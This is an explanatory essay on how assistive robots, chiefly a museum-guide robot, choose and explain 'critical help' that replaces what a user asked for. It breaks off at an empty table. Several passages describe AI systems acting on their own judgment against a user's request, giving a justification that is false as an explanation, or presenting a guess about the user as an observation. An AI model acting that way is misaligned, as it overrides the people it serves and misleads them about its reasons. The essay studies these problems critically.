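# How robots explain help that departs from what the user asked for

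## Help that differs from the request, and why it needs explaining

An assistant that understands what a person wants will sometimes do something other than what the person asked. Human helpers often do this, and researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, have begun to build robots that do it deliberately. The user, however, may see only that the robot ignored the request. The robot therefore needs a way to explain afterwards what it inferred the user wanted and how it arrived at the substitute.

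*Autonomous Critical Help provided by an Artificial Agent* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022) describes a small Italian experiment in which a humanoid robot called Nao ran a virtual museum where each tour covered one period of art. Visitors told the robot their favourite period, the periods that did not interest them and how much detail they wanted, and it then opened a tour. Two of the 26 participants asked for Cubism and got Surrealism. The robot was working as designed, since it chose tours based on the curators' view of which periods mattered most as well as the visitor's tastes, and it picked another tour from the museum's broad category of modern art. Visitors knew that the robot would pick the tour, but someone who has just asked for Cubism may still expect to see it.

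### The task and the levels of help

The vocabulary for such cases comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory of delegation for software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) held that any theory of cooperation needs two complementary notions, delegation and adoption. A client delegates when she needs or likes another agent's action and includes it in her own plan. A helper adopts a client's goal when it takes on that goal because she has it, and only for as long as she has it.

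Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, represent the task a client delegates as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. A client who asks for an action is always also asking for some result of it, and a client who asks for a result is always also asking for at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which. The pairing matters because a helper can produce the requested result through a different action.

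Suppose Anna asks her flatmate Ben to go to the corner shop and buy milk and eggs. The action is the trip to the shop, and the result is milk and eggs in the kitchen. Anna wants them for tomorrow's pancakes, but she has not mentioned this.

| Level | What the helper does | Ben's errand |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Buys milk and eggs at the corner shop |
| Sub-help | Achieves only part of the result | Buys milk at the corner shop, which has no eggs |
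| Over-help | Does what the client asked and more, in service of a larger plan | Buys milk and eggs at the corner shop, and flour for the pancakes |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different action | Buys milk and eggs at the supermarket |
| Critical sub-help | Changes the action and achieves only part of the result | Goes to the supermarket and brings back only milk |
| Critical over-help | Changes the action, achieves the result and serves the larger plan | Buys milk, eggs and flour at the supermarket |
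| Hyper-critical help | Drops the action, and at least part of the result, for an interest the client had overlooked | Sees a tow truck behind Anna's car, moves the car and comes home with nothing |

The list of levels grew over time. The 1999 paper defines literal help and four levels beyond it. The museum papers of 2022 use six levels, leaving out hyper-critical help. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), another museum study from the same institute in Rome, gives all seven.

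Whether a substitution counts as critical help depends on what result the user wanted. Suppose Ben comes back with a packet of ready-made pancakes. He has given critical help if Anna delegated breakfast, but he has failed her if she delegated getting milk and eggs. The museum case has the same ambiguity. A Surrealism tour is critical help for a visitor who wants a rewarding hour with modern art, but much closer to a refusal for one who is writing an essay on Braque. Cantucci and Falcone class every such substitution as critical help, although they describe each participant as aiming to visit the tour of a specific period. Their label therefore depends on a guess about the visitor's goal, and an explanation has to state that guess.

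How much room the helper has depends on how the client specifies the task. In closed delegation, she specifies it completely and expects the helper only to carry it out. In open delegation, she names only a result or an abstract action and leaves the plan to the helper. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that open delegation is more than a convenience, because clients are often ignorant of local and current facts. Anna, for example, may not know that the corner shop shut at six. The same ignorance can make it useful to depart even from a closed request, because the requested action may be impossible, self-defeating, dangerous to the client's other goals, or simply worse than another available option. But the better an agent is at solving problems for itself, the less passively it obeys, and the more likely the client is to get something she did not expect.

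Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, developed this into a theory of adjustable social autonomy. The autonomy is social because it belongs to one agent working for another. It is adjustable from both sides, since the user can give the agent more or less freedom and the agent can itself widen or narrow the task it received. It also has several dimensions: how open the delegation is, whether the agent may reopen the negotiation, how the client controls the work, and how strong the delegation is. On their account a user who changes an agent's autonomy is reacting to a crisis of trust. An agent that changes its own autonomy disagrees with the trust it received, because it has more confidence, or less, in itself or in the circumstances. (An agent that may reopen the negotiation can, of course, just ask whether Surrealism would do.)

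### Beliefs, intentions and other minds

The museum robot follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, inspired by the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. A BDI program holds beliefs, which are information about its surroundings and other agents, and desires, which are states of the world it might bring about. When the program commits to a desire, that desire becomes an intention, and the program carries out a plan, a series of actions or sub-goals, to fulfil it. The robot doesn't need an inner life for this, since a belief here is an entry in a database. The design is attractive because the entries are separate and legible, so the program can record which ones it used to make a choice and later report them in the terms people ordinarily use to explain one another.

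Some of the entries concern the user. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and take them into account when deciding what to do. Ben uses it when he works out that the eggs are for pancakes. Similarly, the robot uses the opening conversation to build a user model, a stored set of beliefs about the visitor's preferences, goals and plans. A robot can use such a model to infer active goals, which are goals the user has or would welcome but did not state.

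Ascription works less well when a person tries to interpret a robot. Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, observe that people strongly tend to treat the things around them as if they had human minds, yet most non-specialists have not had the chance to learn how intelligent systems actually work. Anna can guess why Ben went to the supermarket because she would probably have gone there too in his place, but the museum visitor has no comparable basis for guessing why Nao acted as it did.

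### Collaborative conflicts

The Rome researchers use the term collaborative conflict for the friction that arises when a helper tries to help better, or more deeply, than the client asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected most of these conflicts to end quickly, because the helper means well and the client has normally entitled it to take some initiative. Entitlement here means that both parties know the client is committed not to oppose the initiative or be astonished by it.

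Where a conflict persists, they trace it to one of two sources. The first is that the initiative may cause trouble for the client's goals. It may clash with other parts of her plan, as when a second flatmate is already on the way to the supermarket, or she may know or believe that the substitute action will not have the effect the helper expects. The second is role and status, where the client may hold that the decision was not the helper's to make, however well it turned out. A museum visitor could object on any of these grounds. She may have arranged to discuss the Cubist pictures with a friend, know that Surrealism bores her, or think that the choice is hers to make.

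The theory assumes that the helper means well and has understood the request. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, expressly leave aside conflicts that come from misunderstanding or from the helper's personal interest. A user cannot rule these out. The visitor who finds herself in front of a Dalí cannot tell from the screen whether the robot misheard her, the Cubism tour is out of order, the program ignores requests, the museum is promoting a collection, or the robot intelligently judged that Surrealism would suit her better. Depending on the reason, she should repeat herself, report a fault, insist, discount the advice, or stay and look at the picture.

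It is also reasonable for the visitor to suspect someone else's agenda. The robot's program represents the goals of the museum's curators, and the robot mediates between those goals and the visitor's when it chooses how to help. Cantucci and Falcone say that in their approach the curators' goals serve the visitor's satisfaction, for instance by leading her to an important collection whose value she cannot assess. That may well be true of their museum, but the visitor cannot see it, and the same mechanism would work equally well for curators with less generous aims. Andrew Vonasch and colleagues, who study what they call phantom costs, report earlier findings that people imagine bad intentions and hidden risks when a human or robot makes an overly generous offer and explains it too little.

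For Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, autonomy includes the possibility that a robot will depart from a request or even refuse it, so better engineering will not remove the unexpectedness. *Redefining User Expectations* names two risks. The robot may have misread the user, and the user may resent being tutored by a machine she never asked to teach her. An explanation can help with a misreading, because it shows the user what the robot believes and lets her correct it. It is less clear that an explanation helps with the resentment, and a lecture on why the robot knew better could make matters worse.

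### Explanation and justification

Explaining oneself can mean giving an explanation in the narrow sense or giving a justification. An explanation identifies what caused the choice, while a justification gives reasons why the choice was acceptable, usually by appeal to some value, norm or permission.

*Redefining User Expectations* describes two imagined cases that illustrate the difference between explaining a departure and justifying it, though the paper uses them for another purpose. In both, a visitor wearing body sensors asks the robot to plan a visit to a famous Picasso. In the first, the robot recommends Michelangelo's room because the Picasso room is crowded and the visitor has a passion for the Italian Renaissance. In the second, the sensors register an abnormal heart rate and the robot calls an ambulance. The explanations have much the same form, combining a reading of the situation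 with a judgement about what the visitor needs, but the second needs far less justification. Hardly anyone needs to be told why saving a life matters more than seeing a painting. The first needs some argument that a shorter wait matters more than the picture the visitor came to see, and she may reject that claim even if she believes everything in the explanation.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a preprint reporting three experiments with 3,596 participants, makes the same distinction: a justification tells people which norms and values an action upheld, in addition to why the agent acted. Justifications did more than mere explanations to restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness. The preprint deals with robots that must violate one norm to honour another, which is more serious than changing a tour, but a robot that gives critical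 help is in a similar position. It has set aside the norm of doing as one is asked, and describing its database entries does not by itself justify that choice.

A robot can also give a good justification for its choice that is false as an explanation. It might tell the visitor that the Surrealist rooms are quieter today, which is a good reason to go there, when its selection rule used only her profile and the curators' ratings. An explanation is faithful when the reasons it states are the ones that produced the choice.

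### What an explanation might change

Whether an explanation works depends on what it is meant to affect. The museum researchers, and others who study robots that surprise people, measure several things that are easy to confuse.

Outcome satisfaction is how pleased the user is with what she received, and behaviour satisfaction is how pleased she is with the way the assistant treated her request. Anna may be delighted with the supermarket's eggs and still cross with Ben. *Redefining User Expectations* asked about the two separately, each on a five-point scale. One question was about the quality of the visit, and the other was about the robot's choice compared with the artistic habits the visitor had expressed at the start. A literal tour matches those habits by design, so the second question is probably slightly biased against critical help. The main question in the 26-person pilot mixed the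 two kinds of satisfaction. It asked how satisfied visitors were with the recommendation given the period they had first chosen, so a low score could mean a dull tour or an overridden request.

Surprise is the gap between what the user expected and what she got. The pilot measured it from 1 to 5 without distinguishing positive from negative surprise, so a 5 could mean delight or dismay. The later study used a scale from −5, for strong negative surprise, to 5, for wholly positive surprise, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. It is also unclear which way an explanation should shift the scores, since it may make the choice look more natural or reveal how much the robot had been inferring about the visitor.

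*The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goal when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Because this definition concerns her goal rather than her instructions, a robot could depart from a request and keep her trust, provided that she sees the departure as serving her goal. If she takes it for a malfunction, an early departure may be especially damaging, since the paper cites work by Desai and colleagues in which low reliability damaged trust more the earlier it occurred. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) adds that trust depends on how a robot handles errors and misalignment as well as on whether it completes the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a client may trust an agent to execute a plan but not to devise one. Similarly,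 our visitor may be happy to have Nao describe the pictures without wanting it to pick them. If the robot's guesses about visitors are poor, an explanation can also help them by leading them to trust it less and rely on it less.

Acceptance here is whether the visitor takes the substitute tour and whether she would let the robot choose again. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes trust as in many cases the main factor in how far people accept and use a robot, which makes trust a cause of acceptance rather than the same thing. A visitor may accept Surrealism without trusting the robot at all, because walking out would be awkward, and another may trust it a good deal and still insist on Cubism. The pilot was meant to find out how acceptable critical help is, but none of its five survey questions were about acceptance. They covered the length of the visit, the quality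 and number of the artworks, surprise, and satisfaction with the recommendation, so the pilot's conclusions about acceptability are inferences from those ratings.

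## How a robot picks a substitute and reports its reasons

A robot can faithfully explain a substitution only if it made the choice by steps it can later report. The museum robot chooses with a selection heuristic, an ordered set of rules that it works through until one yields a tour. Cantucci and Falcone designed the system to hold several heuristics and switch between them, but the pilot used only one.

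### The six conditions

The robot compares the visitor's favourite period, rejected periods and preferred detail level with each tour's relevance, detail level and category. Relevance is high, medium or low, depending on how original the curators think the works are and how much the works influenced the history of art. At low detail, the visitor gets basic facts about each work, such as its title, artist and date, and at high detail she also gets a longer description, which Nao can read aloud. The categories are broad groupings such as modern art, which the researchers based on the work of the Italian art historian Giulio Carlo Argan.

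The robot then goes through six conditions, C1 to C6.

| Condition | When it applies | What the robot opens | What the visitor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Her favourite period has high relevance and the detail level she wants | Her favourite, as requested | Nothing |
| C2 | Her favourite has high relevance but a different detail level | Her favourite, at the curators' detail level | The detail level |
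| C3 | Another period has high relevance, the same category and the detail level she wants | That period | Her favourite period |
| C4 | Another period has high relevance and the same category | That period, at the curators' detail level | Her favourite period and the detail level |
| C5 | A period in the next or previous category has the relevance level that follows her favourite's | That period | Her favourite period, its category and any say over detail |
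| C6 | None of the above applies | A random period that she did not reject | Everything except her rejections |

Strictly, only C1 is literal help. C2 also counts as literal help in the pilot because the visitor sees the period she chose. C2 exists because curators may think a certain amount of description is necessary to understand a work. Of the 11 participants in the literal-help group, seven got the detail level they wanted and four did not. One of those four asked for Caravaggio at low detail and got him at high detail, and another asked for contemporary art at high detail and got it at low. Of the 15 participants who got a different period, eight got the detail level they wanted and seven did not.

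A visitor gets her favourite period only if the curators rate it as highly relevant. She can't tell the robot how strongly she prefers it, so a mild preference and a strong one lead to the same tour. All four participants who asked for Cubism got something else, while all four who asked for sixteenth-century Italian painting got it.

If C1 and C2 both fail, the program removes the visitor's favourite and the periods she rejected from the list of candidates. This makes sense for C3 and C4, which offer her something the curators rate more highly, but the favourite stays off the list for C5 and C6 too. If her favourite has medium relevance and the robot finds no match under C3, C4 or C5, she gets a random tour, possibly one of low relevance, even though the tour she asked for was available. That substitution serves neither her nor the curators. The designers could avoid it by having the robot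 fall back on the favourite before choosing at random.

C5 is also ambiguous, because the relevance level "immediately following" the favourite's could be one step up or one step down. A step up would at least give the visitor something more highly rated, but a step down would move her to another category and a less important tour. If her favourite already had low relevance, there would be no lower level.

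The written description of the rule and its pseudo-code, an outline of the program in near-English, differ on the order of the checks. In the written description, the robot searches all the candidates for a C3 match, then all of them for C4, then all of them for C5. In the pseudo-code, it tests one candidate at a time against C3, C4 and C5, and stops at the first match. It keeps a random pick under C6 only if it reaches the end of the list without a match. Suppose the list begins with a period from a neighbouring category that satisfies C5, and Surrealism, which satisfies C3, comes later. A visitor who asked for Cubism would get Surrealism according to the written description and the other period according to the pseudo-code. If the robot followed the pseudo-code but explained itself from the written description, it would tell her that it had found no suitable tour of modern art, when it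 had stopped before reaching one.

### The decision log

To avoid this kind of mismatch, the robot keeps a decision log of the beliefs it uses while choosing. After the visit, it turns the log into speech, following the same order whether or not it changed the tour. It first states the task the visitor gave it, then the beliefs about her that mattered to the choice and any active goals it attributed to her. Next it states its disposition, which is how far it may depart from a request. Last, it gives the criteria it used and the tour it chose.

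The system has two dispositions, and their names are rather misleading. Under the "literal" disposition, the robot tries to achieve the goal the visitor delegated but may change the plan, so it can give critical as well as literal help. Under the "over" disposition, it may also pursue a larger plan that includes the request. The pilot used only the literal disposition. A robot that announced a literal disposition and then explained why it had replaced the tour would confuse almost anyone. It would do better to say, "I may replace the tour you ask for, but I may not add anything to it."

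The active goals are harder to report. In the general design, the robot finds them by ranking the plans it knows by how well they suit the user's profile. If two plans suit her equally well, it prefers the one that satisfies more goals. Instead of this ranking, the museum rule relies on an assumption that a visitor who likes one modern period would welcome a more important one. The programmers built that assumption into C3 and C4, so the robot has no separate entry for it to log and report. Designers of expert systems, programs that reproduce specialist advice, met the same difficulty decades ago. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues conclude from this in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010) that a design must include whatever the explanation will need, even if the program could act without it.

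### What the robot could tell user 21

In the published example of an explanation, a participant, user 21, asked for Cubism at medium detail and had no interest in Greek art, Roman art or the 1600s. The curators gave Cubism low relevance, so C1 and C2 failed. The robot then looked for a highly relevant tour in the same category at medium detail, and C3 supplied one.

The published account identifies this tour as Expressionism in the text but Surrealism in the tables. The text is probably wrong, because every published version of the results table gives Surrealism. If the robot did tell user 21 that it had chosen Expressionism, the participant's later ratings were a response to a false explanation. A smaller inconsistency is that the description of the museum allows only high and low detail, but the tables list many visitors and tours at medium, so the working system presumably had a third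 level.

Taking Surrealism as the tour and following the order of the log, the robot could say:

> "You asked for the Cubism tour. You told me that Cubism is your favourite period, that Greek art, Roman art and the 1600s do not interest you, and that you wanted a medium level of detail. I may replace the tour you ask for, and when I choose, I consider the museum curators' priorities as well as your tastes. The curators give Cubism low relevance, so I looked for a modern art tour with high relevance and medium detail. I opened the Surrealism tour because it met all three conditions."

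This speech reports the steps of C3 accurately, but a curious visitor might still ask how Cubism could have low relevance, since historians commonly count it among the most influential movements of the twentieth century. Cantucci and Falcone also connect relevance to the museum's collection, so the curators may only mean that their own Cubist pictures are minor. That claim is much easier to accept, and the robot should make clear whether it means the movement or the museum's pictures.

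She might also ask why she got Surrealism rather than Expressionism. Another participant who had asked for Cubism got Expressionism at medium detail. If that tour also had high relevance, as the text of the example implies, both tours satisfied C3 and the robot took whichever came first in its list. The log would need to record that too, because otherwise the speech suggests that only the Surrealism tour qualified.

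The speech also leaves out the assumption that connects the visitor's request to the substitute. The robot could add, "I assumed that someone who likes Cubism would also enjoy other important modern art." The visitor is better placed to correct this assumption than anything else the robot could tell her.

### Whether a shared category means a shared taste

Cantucci and Falcone defend the assumption by arguing that periods in the same category are more alike than periods in different ones. They suggest that a visitor whose favourite is Impressionism will probably prefer modern art to ancient art. This is plausible, but the robot's choice depends on a stronger claim, because a visitor can prefer modern art to ancient art and still dislike Surrealism.

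Argan's categories organise the history of art, but people's tastes may depend on other things, such as colour, subject or degree of abstraction. The museum's modern art runs from Romanticism to Surrealism, so a visitor who likes Cubism because it breaks objects into planes may find little to enjoy in Dalí, who painted impossible scenes in a fairly traditional way. One participant asked for Futurism, whose founder rejected the art of the past, and got Romanticism. Two participants who asked for Baroque got a much closer substitute, Caravaggio, whom historians often treat as a founder of Baroque painting.

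Visitors' rejections are also evidence about their tastes. User 21 turned down Greek art, Roman art and the 1600s, which fits a general liking for modern art. But the program uses rejections only to remove periods from the list. It treats every period the visitor did not mention as still interesting to her, though she may have tired of listing her dislikes.

The pilot could not show whether the assumption holds. To test it, the researchers would have needed to give some visitors a substitute from their favourite's category and others an equally relevant one from elsewhere, then compare how much each group liked its substitute. The robot could also have avoided most of the guesswork by asking each visitor for a second favourite. It could then have told a visitor that it opened the Surrealism tour because Surrealism was their second choice, which is a far better reason than Surrealism's place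 in Argan's scheme.

### Explaining a random choice

If C6 produced the tour, an honest robot can say, "I found no tour that met my criteria, so I picked one at random from the periods you had not rejected." This explains how the robot chose, but it cannot explain why the visitor got Gothic rather than Romanticism, because there was no reason. A random choice can be justified, for instance if a visitor has asked for a surprise, but the museum rule provides no such justification.

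The standard order of explanation could mislead the visitor here. If the robot states her favourite period and preferred detail level and then names the tour, she will assume that those preferences led to the choice. The robot should make clear that they explain why the earlier conditions failed but had no influence on the draw. It should also admit that her favourite tour was available and that the robot's program had ruled it out. An apology and an offer to open that tour would probably help her more than further explanation.

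The robot may have made random choices in the pilot. It gave Romanticism to three participants, including one who had asked for Impressionism, but gave Symbolism to a participant who had asked for Romanticism. If Romanticism had high relevance, C1 or C2 should have granted that last request. Without high relevance, Romanticism could not have been chosen by C3 or C4 for the participant who wanted Impressionism. C5 could not have chosen it either, because it searches only neighbouring categories, and Cantucci and Falcone place Impressionism and Romanticism in the same category. The choice was therefore random, unless the curators' ratings changed between visits or the program did not follow its published description. Readers cannot tell which happened because the tables do not list the condition that produced each tour, though the robot's logs should have recorded it.

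### Goals, beliefs or rules

Well before the museum robot, researchers were building BDI agents that explain their actions. Harbers, Broekens and their co-workers developed theirs for training simulations, in which a trainee works alongside virtual characters and needs to understand why they act as they do. Each character's goals form a hierarchy, from larger goals down to smaller ones and then actions, and its beliefs determine when it adopts each goal. The same structure produces both the behaviour and the explanation, so the character can explain an action by the goal above it, the belief that triggered it, or what it plans to do next. In the museum, the goal above "open the Surrealism tour" might be to give the visitor a rewarding hour, and one of the triggering beliefs is that Cubism has low relevance.

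Harbers and colleagues ran three small studies to find out which kind of explanation people prefer. They expected the answer to depend on how an action relates to its goal, for example whether it is one step in a sequence or one of several alternatives. Choosing a tour is the second type, for which the results conflict. In one study, 20 people who knew little about firefighting chose the explanations they found most useful for a virtual fire commander's actions. For choices between alternatives, they picked the belief that triggered the action 85% of the time. In another, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5, with ten people rating each kind. For choices between alternatives, explanations that gave the goal averaged 3.0, while those that gave the belief averaged 2.4.

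The researchers suggest that familiarity with the task may explain the difference. Beliefs are usually harder to guess than goals, so a newcomer learns more from hearing them, while someone who knows the task may care more about the larger purpose. This is a reasonable guess, but the two studies also differed in subject and in whether people picked or rated explanations. If the guess is right, museum visitors should mostly want to hear the robot's beliefs, because even those who know a lot about art are new to how the robot chooses.

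Neither kind did very well alone in the pancake study, where even the best averages were near the middle of the scale. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues present the same experiment in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* and conclude that every type of action seems to need at least one element besides the goal directly above it. For a choice between alternatives, they advise designers either to include more elements or to replace the abstract step of choosing with a meaningful smaller goal. For example, a robot guide could say "I wanted to show you the most important modern art we have" instead of the uninformative "I did it in order to choose a tour", so that the visitor learns something about why she is looking at Surrealism.

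A larger experiment supports combining the two. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024), asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. When the robot prepared a meal, for example, the belief explanation was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Each participant rated seven explanations of each kind on a seven-point scale, so each kind could score at most 49. The median total was 42 for explanations that gave both a goal and a belief, 38 for beliefs alone, 36 for goals alone and 20 for explanations that only restated the action. The difference between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. The combination received the highest score, or tied for it, from 64% of participants, and the other 36% rated another kind higher. Kaptein, in the doctoral thesis *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, likewise reports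 that people differ in the type of explanation they prefer, and argues for personalising explanations.

Goals did far worse in an experiment on unexpected actions. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that behaved in puzzling ways. In the paper's main example, a user asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups where they are. A sensible reason would be that the robot cannot open the door while holding cups. Participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

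| What the explanation gave | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

These results conflict less with those of Kopecka and colleagues than they seem to. The user in the dishwasher example already knows that the robot is trying to clear the table, because she asked it to, so its goal doesn't help her understand why it went to the dishwasher first. In the museum, "I wanted you to enjoy your visit" wouldn't explain the substitution either, because it is an equally good reason to open the Cubism tour. A goal helps explain a substitution only if the substitute serves it better than what the user requested. For user 21, a short explanation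 combining such a goal with the key circumstance might be, "I wanted to show you the most important modern art we have, and our curators don't rate our Cubism tour highly."

People also seem to want explanations about that short. In the third study by Harbers and colleagues, eight navy instructors wrote 88 explanations of characters' actions in a shipboard fire. Sixty-two contained one goal or belief, and the other 26 contained two. The full speech for user 21 has about ten such elements. The log should include all of them because a visitor may ask about any one, but the robot does not have to recite them all.

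The evidence from these experiments applies only loosely to critical help. The robots and characters explained routine actions or unexpected ways of carrying out a task, whereas the museum robot replaced what the visitor had asked for. Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin, who study virtual advisers, observe that most explainable agents have so far explained their behaviour by citing their own beliefs and goals, but the museum robot must also cite the visitor's goals and the curators'. Montese writes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* (2026) that many existing methods assume an agent has a single goal or several independent ones, which does not suit a robot serving both visitors and curators.

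None of the experiments tested whether people want to hear the rule itself. Expert systems often explained their conclusions by listing the rules they had applied, and the museum robot does the same when it reports its criteria. The belief "The curators give Cubism low relevance" explains why a visitor got today's tour. From the rule "I open your favourite period only if the curators give it high relevance", she can also learn that asking for Cubism again tomorrow will not work, whatever level of detail she chooses.

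## Telling users what the robot believes about them

In the pilot, nearly everything the museum robot believed about a visitor came directly from her answers. The general design behind it allows for much more guessing. A robot built to that design first lists features in a profile, such as age, education and taste in art, which it perceives, infers or asks about. From the profile it builds a fuller user model, adding beliefs, goals and plans that the visitor never mentioned. If she seems young and well educated, likes Impressionism and hates ancient art, the robot attributes to her whatever its database associates with people like that.

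Each stored belief or plan has a suitability score, which measures how well it fits a given type of user. An active goal such as seeing more of the modern collection comes from a plan with a high score, so it depends on guesses that the visitor belongs to a certain type and that people of that type have the goal. A robot that tells her "You wanted to see more modern art" is making a claim about her based on evidence about the type.

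### Stereotypes

Programs have profiled people by type since at least Grundy, which acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Grundy asked a new user for a few words of self-description and inferred the rest. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) explains that asking users about everything would take too long and that people are not very reliable about themselves. When asked to describe themselves, they tend to mention whatever sets them apart from the people around them.

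A stereotype in Grundy is a collection of characteristics. Each has a value and a rating from 0 to 1,000, which expresses how confident the program is that someone of that type has the characteristic. The sports-person stereotype, for instance, gives a liking for thrills of 5 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a rating of 700. Certain events, which Rich calls triggers, activate a stereotype. The name John activates the one for men. When several active stereotypes disagree about a value on such a scale, Grundy takes an average weighted by their ratings:

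v = (r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here v₁ is the value that the first stereotype predicts and r₁ is its rating. Suppose a museum robot used the same rule to estimate how much a visitor likes abstract art. If one stereotype predicted 4 with a rating of 600 and another predicted −2 with a rating of 300, the result would be 2, a mild liking that neither stereotype predicted. If the robot reported only the 2, the visitor would not learn that the evidence conflicted. Grundy stored a justification with every belief, listing the stereotypes or inferences that had produced it, so it had the information needed to reveal such a conflict.

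Grundy also used its reasons to find out why a suggestion had failed. In a published dialogue, a man describes himself as humorous, adventurous and Jewish, among other things. Grundy suggests a novel about a woman who becomes a nun but backs out just before her final vows, and he says it does not sound good. The program then checks its reasons for expecting him to like the book, starting with those it is least sure of. It asks whether the trouble was the depth of the characters, the amount of romance or the politics, and he says no each time. He says yes when it asks whether he is uninterested in the relationship of man to God. Grundy had taken "Jewish" as a sign of interest in religious ideas, and it now corrects that belief. The man could hardly have corrected it unprompted, since he did not know Grundy held it. He still doesn't know where it came from, because Grundy asked about the belief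 without mentioning the stereotype.

Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. They thought 72% of the books it suggested from their user models sounded good (102 of 141), compared with 47% of books picked at random (54 of 114). The difference probably overstates how well Grundy chose books, because Grundy also used the user model to decide which features of a book to mention. For the random books, it picked those features at random too, so some users may have been responding to a better description.

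The stereotypes were often right. They predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth fitted three separate stereotypes that predicted the interest, but he told Rich that he definitely did not have it. Several stereotypes may make the same prediction only because they all rely on the same few words, so a robot should be careful about presenting their agreement as proof.

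### What she said, what the robot saw and what it guessed

An explanation should let the visitor tell these apart, because she would challenge each one differently. Ordinary phrasing is enough to make the distinction clear.

| Where the belief came from | Example | How the robot could put it |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor said it | She has no interest in Greek art | "You told me that Greek art doesn't interest you." |
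| The robot observed it | She kept one Picasso open for ten minutes | "I noticed that you kept the Picasso open for ten minutes." |
| The robot guessed it | She would like more Picasso | "I guessed that you would like more Picasso, because you kept that one open so long." |

A robot can easily present a guess as an observation, as in "I noticed that you like Picasso." The robot noticed only that the user stayed for ten minutes, and she may have spent that time on the phone.

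In *Human Computer Interaction*, from the European research consortium ERCIM, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, describes user models she built that record where each belief about the user came from and how the system interpreted that source, so that the interface can tell the user why the system holds the belief. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between what a chatbot remembers and what it infers. If Alice asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave, the chatbot can store the request itself in memory, but it can only infer her role at work, her relationship with the manager and the state of her health.

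Wilson, Gilpin and Rabkina (2020), in *A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation*, describe a robot that helps people sort their pills. In their example, a user is filling a weekly pill box, and one of her drugs is Levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that she has to take before physical activity. She has physiotherapy at one o'clock on Wednesday and likes to take the pill a few hours ahead, so the robot suggests the Wednesday morning compartment. If she asks why, it mentions the rule about activity, the appointment and her preference. The program also works out that the noon compartment would be correct if she preferred to take Levodopa just before activity. The spoken explanation leaves this out, but including it would show her what would change if she corrected the robot about her preference.

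Wilson and colleagues want the robot to infer such preferences by analogy. They plan to use Analogical Theory of Mind, a program that models how people learn to reason about what others want and believe. The program can learn from a handful of examples, and when a user objected to an explanation, the robot would turn her objection into a new one. Their demonstration did not include any of this. The user supplied the preference herself, the explanation was a string of symbolic statements, and they report no trial with users.

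The program's internal trace labels each fact with its origin, such as the calendar, a database of common knowledge or the user's stated preference. In the sample dialogue, the robot leaves out the labels and says, "Since you prefer to take it a few hours before activity". That is fine if the user has told the robot so. Once the robot infers preferences by analogy, it would be using the same words to present a guess as something she had said, and she might go along with it, assuming she had told the robot and forgotten. When the subject is medication, the robot should say that it is guessing.

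### How good the guesses are

A robot's guesses about people can be useful even when they describe the person badly. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a household robot that watches people for several days, gets feedback each evening and builds a profile of their traits and habits. The robot's help was scored from 0 to 1, with deductions for tasks it missed and unwanted tasks it did. When it served three people in turn in the same home, it scored 0.439 with the trait profile and 0.239 without it. With one person in one home, the scores were 0.505 and 0.481, so the profile seems to have helped mainly by letting the robot tell people apart.

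Language models with assigned personalities played the people, so traits were likely to matter. Even so, the robot's estimates of their personality scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the assigned scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. A robot that read such a profile aloud would often tell people false things about themselves.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can work out goals a user has not stated. Their motivating example is a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on her credit card, but it pays immediately from her current account and triggers overdraft fees. They formally define a request as misaligned if some sequence of actions would achieve every goal the user stated but not every goal she has.

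They built 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. In each problem, an imaginary user has between two and six goals, but the robot is given only some of them. The user also has a few false beliefs about the starting situation, and her plan would not work in reality. The language model received the user's plan, her beliefs, the true situation and the goals the robot already had, and had to list all her goals.

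None of the models asked a question, but the prompt had told them to name the goals. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan had each model write questions first. Another language model, given the user's goals, played the user and answered the questions. The table gives the percentage of hidden goals that two of the models found with and without the answers, using the same wording.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
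|---|---|---|---|---|
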